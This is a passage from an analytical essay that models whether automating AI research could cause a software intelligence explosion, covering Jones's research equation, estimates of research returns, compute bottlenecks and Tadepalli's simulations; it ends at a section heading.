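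The suspicion is almost impossible to disprove, but the 2022 revision shows that Cotra could reach dates ten years apart with assumptions she considered reasonable. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a criticism that does not depend on her motives. He noted that Cotra used single values, instead of ranges, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the rate at which compute prices fall. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

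### Davidson's model with newer figures

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox's 2025 update to the Full Takeoff Model moved the date for human-level AI to 2030. It attributes this to Epoch AI's newer growth rates, but Crox also changed the compute requirement, and that change had the larger effect.

He raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5× a year to 12× (his figures differ somewhat from the retrospective's). This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Because the model puts six orders of magnitude of compute between 1% and 100% automation, this guess implies that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The lower requirement alone moved full automation to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The average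 across faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

Crox considered any share of research tasks from 1% to 10% plausible. His slow scenario combines 1% with a wider gap and slower growth in compute, and reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. His fast scenario combines 10% with a narrower gap and no slowdown, and reaches full automation by the end of 2026. Hong's tests in November 2026 are strong evidence against the fast scenario, since none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

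## When AI research speeds up AI research: the basic equation

Davidson's thresholds determine when AI can take over research tasks. How much faster AI then improves depends on how much progress the extra research brings. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of feedback loop in 1965, when he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing a better successor.

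Good's argument leaves open whether each improvement comes faster than the last. Suppose a new machine is twice as good at research as its designers, but the next improvement is four times as hard to find. That improvement will take twice as long, so progress slows even though each machine is better than the one before. Improvements come faster only if research ability grows faster than research difficulty. Most recent models compare the two with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth.

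### Jones's equation

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the knowledge stock, written as S in the earlier equations. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that converts labour into progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make knowledge grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it grow only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

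The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the knowledge stock quadruples, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before. They still add twice as much knowledge in absolute terms, because the stock is four times as large. With a positive β, a constant research staff cannot keep doubling efficiency at a constant pace, although existing knowledge may still help them find more.

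Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling held up for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model used the same equation, with experiment compute in place of L.

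### Knowledge as a horizontal axis

Jones's equation describes change over time, but a little calculus turns it into a relationship between knowledge and total research. Tadepalli gives the result:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (the sum of L^λ over time)

Here A₀ is the initial knowledge stock. If λ is 1, the sum is the total number of researcher-years, and the calendar date doesn't matter. A thousand people working for ten years make the same progress as ten thousand people working for one. Cumulative research effort can therefore serve as a horizontal axis, as effective compute can.

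The value of β determines how far apart the doublings are on this axis. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years, the second takes about 1,400, the third 2,000 and the fourth 2,800. A workforce of constant size would take longer over each doubling, while one that grew fast enough could finish them at regular intervals, which would appear as a straight line on a chart against calendar time.

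If λ is below 1, a crash programme gets less from the same number of researcher-years than a smaller, longer programme does. With λ at 0.5, a thousand people working for ten years add 10 × √1,000, or about 316 units, to the sum. Ten thousand people working for one year add only 100. The horizontal axis then has to show cumulative effort after subtracting duplication, and a forecaster needs a value for λ to draw it.

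### Replacing human researchers with AI

So far L has depended on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, so that

L = C × A

where C is now the inference compute that a company uses to run AI researchers. If a better algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many. Ord points out that Moravec and another computer scientist, Ray Solomonoff, made the same move long ago in models where AI labour speeds up Moore's law.

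The starting workforce of AI researchers could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI with expert research ability would need about as much compute to run as current models, which nobody can check yet.

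Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Now hold C fixed, so that only A changes. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

r = λ ÷ β > 1

This is the basic condition for a software intelligence explosion. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

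The condition is stricter while people still do some of the work. If people and AI are interchangeable and the number of people is fixed, doubling A doubles only the AI part of the workforce. Progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by AI's share of research labour is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, AI has to supply more than 83% of the labour, measured by how much research it does. That share could rise quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the world's total research effort at less than 5% a year, and estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's.

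A feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that most technologies have one. Better computer chips, for example, have long helped engineers design still better chips. AI that makes researchers more productive is already part of a feedback loop, whatever the value of r.

### Slow acceleration at first

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. If r is 0.8 instead, then λ is 0.4, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

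| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 1.7 years |

After the first year, efficiency has risen 4.2-fold if r is 1.2 and 3.8-fold if r is 0.8. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by much more than that, so one year's data would not be enough to tell whether the loop was speeding up or slowing down.

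The acceleration is slow at first because the two opposing effects nearly cancel. With r at 1.2, λ − β is only 0.1, so the growth rate rises with the tenth root of A. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to increase ten-billion-fold, which takes about 33 doublings and 6.7 years. If the equation still held, efficiency would then double infinitely many times in the next nine months. Ord argues that such models must stop matching reality before then. An r above 1 also doesn't establish that software can improve ten-billion-fold.

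### How researchers estimate r

The simplest method uses a period in which knowledge and research effort both grew steadily. As in the slowdown model, r is then the ratio of the two growth rates:

r = growth of A ÷ growth of L

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the American economy. Productivity grew 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had found 0.32 with a related method. If AI research resembled research in general, self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

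Estimates for software are much higher. Erdil and colleagues have their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play. The researchers convert this improvement into an equivalent reduction in computing time, and measure research effort by the number of tests the developers run on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

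Less detailed data from other fields give values above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared efficiency growth in several branches of AI with growth in the number of published papers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared doubling times in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) took 1.2 as its central value, based on computer vision. Its distribution gives 0.4 to 1.2 the same probability as 1.2 to 3.6, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. Tadepalli divided a pooled estimate of efficiency growth, based mainly on inference, by the growth in AI companies' staff.

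| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

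Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The highest central estimate is for language models, the most relevant field, but the chess data are better. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues, gives the chess result more weight than their estimates for other software.

### Why the estimates are weak

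Most of these studies have very little data. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. This is effectively a single data point, so the answer depends heavily on what they assumed beforehand. Even with 66 yearly observations of the American economy, a standard test could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that extra research had no effect on productivity.

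Measures of research effort are also poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

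Research depends on compute as well as staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that language models' training efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year and OpenAI's staff by 0.85. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 1.3. OpenAI's compute spending grew faster than its staff, at 1.3 log points a year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, r falls to 0.96, close to the 0.95 in the slowdown model. Estimates of r for the same company over the same years can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the weight given to compute, even before considering whether scarce experiment compute would hold back an all-AI workforce.

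Researchers disagree even more about efficiency growth, the numerator of the fraction. With Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 log points a year for staff growth, Epoch AI's guess of a 10× annual efficiency gain implies an r of 2.7. Counting only the gains that do not depend on scale implies about 0.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion made two opposing errors. They used estimates of software progress that were too low, but they also ignored how much that progress depended on growing compute. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in his model.

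Another problem is that most estimates of r use training efficiency, whereas the substitution L = C × A works if A is inference efficiency. More efficient inference lets a company run more AI researchers on the same compute. Better training produces more capable AI, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable AI is worth. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. If research benefits greatly from small gains in ability, the true r could be higher than estimated.

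### From r to a forecast

How quickly progress would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone does not determine it. Chan and colleagues use averages from Ho and Whitfill's work, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

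The 17-month estimate is uncertain. When research effort and knowledge have both grown steadily, the data can show the ratio of λ to β but very little about either exponent. In the American data, the two series were so closely correlated that the 66 observations provided only about three observations' worth of information for separating their effects. A λ of 1.40 is also strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

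All of these calculations also apply the equation far outside the conditions economists developed it for. Research effort and productivity in the whole economy grow by a few percent a year, whereas research effort in a software intelligence explosion would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

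Chan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has support well beyond the small group that developed these models. But the paper is not an independent check on the estimates, because Davidson and Eth also co-wrote it. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and say that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. To improve the estimates of r, they want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

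I would put it more cautiously than they do.

The central estimates of r range from 0.83 to 1.89, and the choice of inputs alone can move an estimate across the threshold, so the data are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown after full automation.

### Loops through chip design and chip production

Holding C fixed isolates the effect of software, but AI could also help to design better chips and make more of them. Suppose that doubling research labour eventually yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of the computation each chip can do. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but their gains multiply, so together they yield 1.1 doublings of AI labour, and progress accelerates. The condition for acceleration is then that the values of r for software and chip design add up to more than 1.

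The historical value of r for chips looks far higher than 0.3. Chip density doubled about every two years, or 0.35 log points a year, while research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or 0.07 log points a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. That is too high for this purpose, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. AI labour without the extra equipment would achieve less. According to Erdil and colleagues, the result for chips also changes a lot with the choice of input measure.

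Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse combined loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, which treats AI as one sector in a wider economy where advances in one field help others. They derive conditions under which automated research labour and economic output would grow without limit in finite time. In Chan and colleagues' summary, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody yet has data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow progress.

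Making more chips speeds up software progress even if their design never improves. If r for software is 0.8 and the number of chips grows 1.5× a year, an all-AI workforce eventually improves efficiency by about 5× a year, because each gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Human researchers whose numbers grew 1.5× a year would improve it by only 1.4× a year. Software self-improvement that would fade with a fixed number of chips can therefore sustain rapid progress while that number grows.

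For that growth to accelerate too, AI has to increase the supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes one way this could happen, a loop in which higher output pays for more compute and data. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could also speed up robotics and automate chip factories.

The chip loops are much slower than the software loop. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, but hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction. Even if AI designed a chip ten times as good in a week, the company could not run more AI researchers on it until a factory had produced it.

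## Limits from experiment compute and from tasks AI cannot do

A company that could run millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips to test their ideas on, and it might still need people for some of the work. Replacing research labour with C × A, as in the last section, leaves out both limits. Either one could stall the loop, however cheap AI labour became.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

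Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more experiment compute. How much extra research it does depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [w × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, X is experiment compute, L is labour from people and AI combined, and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which stood for the logistic function in earlier formulas. When σ is 1, the formula becomes X^w × L^(1−w).

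If the two inputs have equal weight, X stays at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1. Multiplying labour by ten then raises research effort from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8. The table also covers other elasticities and larger workforces.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× the labour | 1,000× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
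| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No ceiling |

Below an elasticity of 1, the fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour raises research effort most of the way to that ceiling, and adding more researchers after that contributes almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived how this changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − w). If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

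*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute has a weight of about two thirds, so in the middle case r would have to exceed 3. The central estimates of r in the last section are all well below 3.

Estimates of σ used to come from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, in an argument that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.7 limits AI progress to between five and six times today's pace, even with unlimited researchers. Other economic estimates imply limits from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

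Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. These are judgements, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. But there are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures. The ratio of labour to capital in the underlying studies often varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without allowing for workers who think faster or better.

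A limit of about 30 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, which at first gives nearly the same results as an elasticity of 1. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the research effort at 0.83 and 3.2 times at 1, but 100,000 times the labour gives 20 times the effort at 0.83 and 316 times at 1. Forethought therefore expects compute to become a serious constraint late in an explosion, if one begins at all. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

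### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff, then

log(X ÷ L) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, for example, the elasticity is 2.

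Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions. When X was the raw amount of experiment compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could easily replace compute. When X was the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

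The answers differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, companies spent a rising share of their research budgets on compute and a falling share on staff. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure companies seem to have been replacing people with a cheaper input. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably could not easily do without it.

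The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies vary it. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A different constant ratio would give the same elasticity, but an error this large gives little reason to believe the ratio was constant.

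The estimate for raw compute is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49. A different way of calculating the price of compute gives 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results.

Both later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and that paper's lead author wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, was not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

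### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

The right version depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues consider this unclear, but they conclude that if experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a test at one small size can mislead. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so such a test would have greatly underestimated its value at larger scales. Testing it at several sizes would have shown the advantage growing.

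However, shrinking experiments by a fixed factor raises the ceiling on progress once but doesn't remove it. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant gain from extrapolation changes neither the estimated elasticity nor the condition for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, researchers would have to learn from experiments that used an ever-smaller fraction of the compute in a frontier training run.

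Forethought notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same compute. If the same improvement also doubles its AI labour, both inputs to F double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. The objection is that frontier models also improve. If experiments have to match their capability, the efficiency gain cancels out and the number of useful experiments stays the same.

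Forethought replies that frontier-sized experiments have already become scarcer. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet there is little sign that algorithmic progress has slowed. This is evidence against an elasticity of zero, which would mean that extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same period. The leading companies may also have avoided the shortage by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

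Better judgement about which experiments to run would help too, but AI agents have not been reliable at this. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents tasks in improving the pre-training of language models. Under the standard rules, each agent could do three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a variant where agents could divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size, they often did worse. The test is from May 2026, so newer models may do better. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work.

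### Testing the bottleneck directly

Historical data may never settle the question, because companies' staff, compute and training runs all grew together. In 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposed deliberately varying these inputs. One suggestion was to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much the budget affected the improvements they found. Another was to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

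According to the proposal, the second kind of experiment may be impractical. Testing whether an improvement works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Researchers could also draw false conclusions from good data by analysing it with the wrong model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomising both labour and compute across teams inside an AI company. Since this would be expensive, it offers two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

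Few managers could guess accurately enough for the survey to distinguish between elasticities. With equal weights in the production function, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2. A tenfold increase separates the cases much better, at 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times, and a company can increase AI labour tenfold far more easily than it can hire ten times as many people. The AI version of the experiment therefore looks the most promising, although its results would apply only to the AI labour available at the time.

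The self-improvement loop could also stall because of tasks that AI cannot do. One reader of the 2025 proposal thought it more useful to study the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing each one.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of inference compute on those tasks, so doing a task better with the same compute also counts. He holds the numbers of chips and people fixed.

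Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do, H the number of human researchers, and N the amount of AI labour that the chips supply, measured in human researchers. Total research output cannot exceed either of these limits:

H ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

H + N

The elasticity σ now describes how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*. At this value tasks are complements, so a lot of progress on some cannot fully make up for a lack of progress on others.

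Suppose efficiency keeps improving but AI remains stuck at half of all tasks. N can grow without limit, but the human half of the work holds research to 5.9 times what people could do alone. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of tasks, but any fixed share eventually stops the acceleration. (The maximum speedup of 1 ÷ (1 − x)³ in Davidson's 2023 report is the same formula with an elasticity of about 0.67.)

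Suppose AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, so the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more of the work. If that labour is equivalent to three researchers for every human researcher, total research can never exceed four times what the humans could do alone, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. Because ideas get harder to find, a workforce that has stopped growing makes slower and slower progress.

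Sustained acceleration therefore requires improvements in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research. The capability returns are the number of times the human limit, H ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)), doubles when cumulative research doubles. The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles for the same increase in research. This is r from the last section, measured with inference efficiency. Both returns have to exceed 1, and the lower one eventually determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

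AI that never automates everything can still cause an explosion if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues found a similar result for combined loops in the wider economy. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, or explosive growth, within six years.

A similar limit can apply to parts of the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, cutting one's use to zero only halves the total. Growth would speed up, then stall until AI can also improve the other process. AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least with new model designs.

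### From task lengths to an automated share

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needed to know how quickly the automated share of AI research tasks is growing, but nobody has a full list of those tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but it published only aggregate figures.

He used time horizons instead. Suppose AI can do every research task up to its time horizon, h, and none that takes longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all research hours that people would spend on tasks no longer than h. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than h falls as a power of h:

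1 − a ∝ h^(−k)

He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that people still do. If people still do 40% of the work, one doubling cuts their share to 16% and a second cuts it to 6.5%.

The estimate of k comes from 96 METR tasks with measured human times, but only 15 of them take longer than four hours. Fitting the distribution from one hour upwards instead gives a k of 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. The longest task takes 18.5 hours, but the best models' horizons reached about a working week in November 2026, so the calculation now depends on task lengths that the sample does not cover.

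The assumption that AI can do every shorter task is also too generous. GPT-5, for example, always failed some tasks and always succeeded at others of similar length. If AI still cannot do some short but essential tasks as its horizon grows, the human share will shrink more slowly than the formula implies.

With these assumptions, the rest is arithmetic. METR's time horizons have grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, because an explosion on fixed chips could not rely on growing training compute. Research staff grew by 0.86 log points a year. The capability returns are then

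(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli reports an exponent of 3.45. Doubling cumulative research would therefore raise the human limit about 11-fold, but research output would rise that much only if AI labour also kept up.

The efficiency returns, given as 1.07 in the last section, are much closer to the threshold. That figure is calculated from efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year, a weighted average in which the fall in inference costs counts for half and three measures of training efficiency count for a sixth each. Using only the inference figure, which is closest to the quantity used in the model, would raise the returns to 1.36. Tadepalli included the others because the inference figure covers few AI models and a short period.

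### A simulation close to the threshold

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates.

| | Point estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in the 49% of draws where the capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1. In another 37%, only the capability returns did. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck in this model.

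The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty, so the faster horizon growth of 2026 does little to raise the chance of an explosion in this model unless it also reflects faster efficiency gains.

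The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different figure. The inputs also come from different periods. For example, staff growth is measured from late 2022, while the inference data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

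The model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute, since its chips do nothing but run AI researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's elasticity near zero is right, a shortage of experiments could stop the loop even in draws that count as explosions. A shortage of training compute could do the same if new algorithms work well only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

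capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company can do larger training runs.

The model may also understate the chance of an explosion because it omits the wider effects of better research judgement. It would count AI that chose research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that one task, but such AI could also make every other task more productive and get more out of a fixed supply of experiment compute.

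## How long each round of improvement takes and where it stops

In Jones's equation, a gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce at once, and the larger workforce immediately starts on the next gain. A real company has to design an improvement, test it and usually train a new model before its AI researchers get any better. The time one round takes is called the generation time. It determines whether progress could ever reach infinity, which the equation predicts whenever r is above 1 and AI does all the research.

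### Faster than exponential, but finite

Suppose knowledge, A, grows at a rate equal to its square, dA/dt = A², with time in years. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose the gains arrive once a year, so that each round adds A² to A. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite because only finitely many rounds have happened by any date, and each added a finite amount.

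Ord therefore separates super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from singular growth, which reaches infinity by a particular date. Most recent models use a power of A, which makes any super-exponential growth singular too. Some other smooth equations, such as dA/dt = A × ln A, give super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite. If A starts at 10, it passes 10⁷ within two years and 10²⁰ within about three. Research might follow this equation if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord admits that this case is fragile in smooth models, since ideas getting harder to find could easily rule it out. When progress comes in rounds of fixed length, however, super-exponential growth is never singular.

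Infinity becomes possible again if the rounds keep getting shorter. Let Aₙ be the level of AI after n rounds and Tₙ the length of the nth round. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

(A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … grows without limit.

For A to grow past every level before a fixed date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any fixed amount. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish by any date. If the second fails, A stays within some fixed limit, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

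If rounds shorten too slowly, larger gains per round cannot make A infinite in a finite time. Ord gives two examples, here with A starting at 1 and time in years. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, has no limit, so A never becomes infinite, although it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Those rounds fit into about 101 years, so A does reach infinity, but after a century it has risen by only about 500. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which process is more worrying, since only the second reaches infinity but the first produces enormous growth much sooner.

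### Solomonoff's four years

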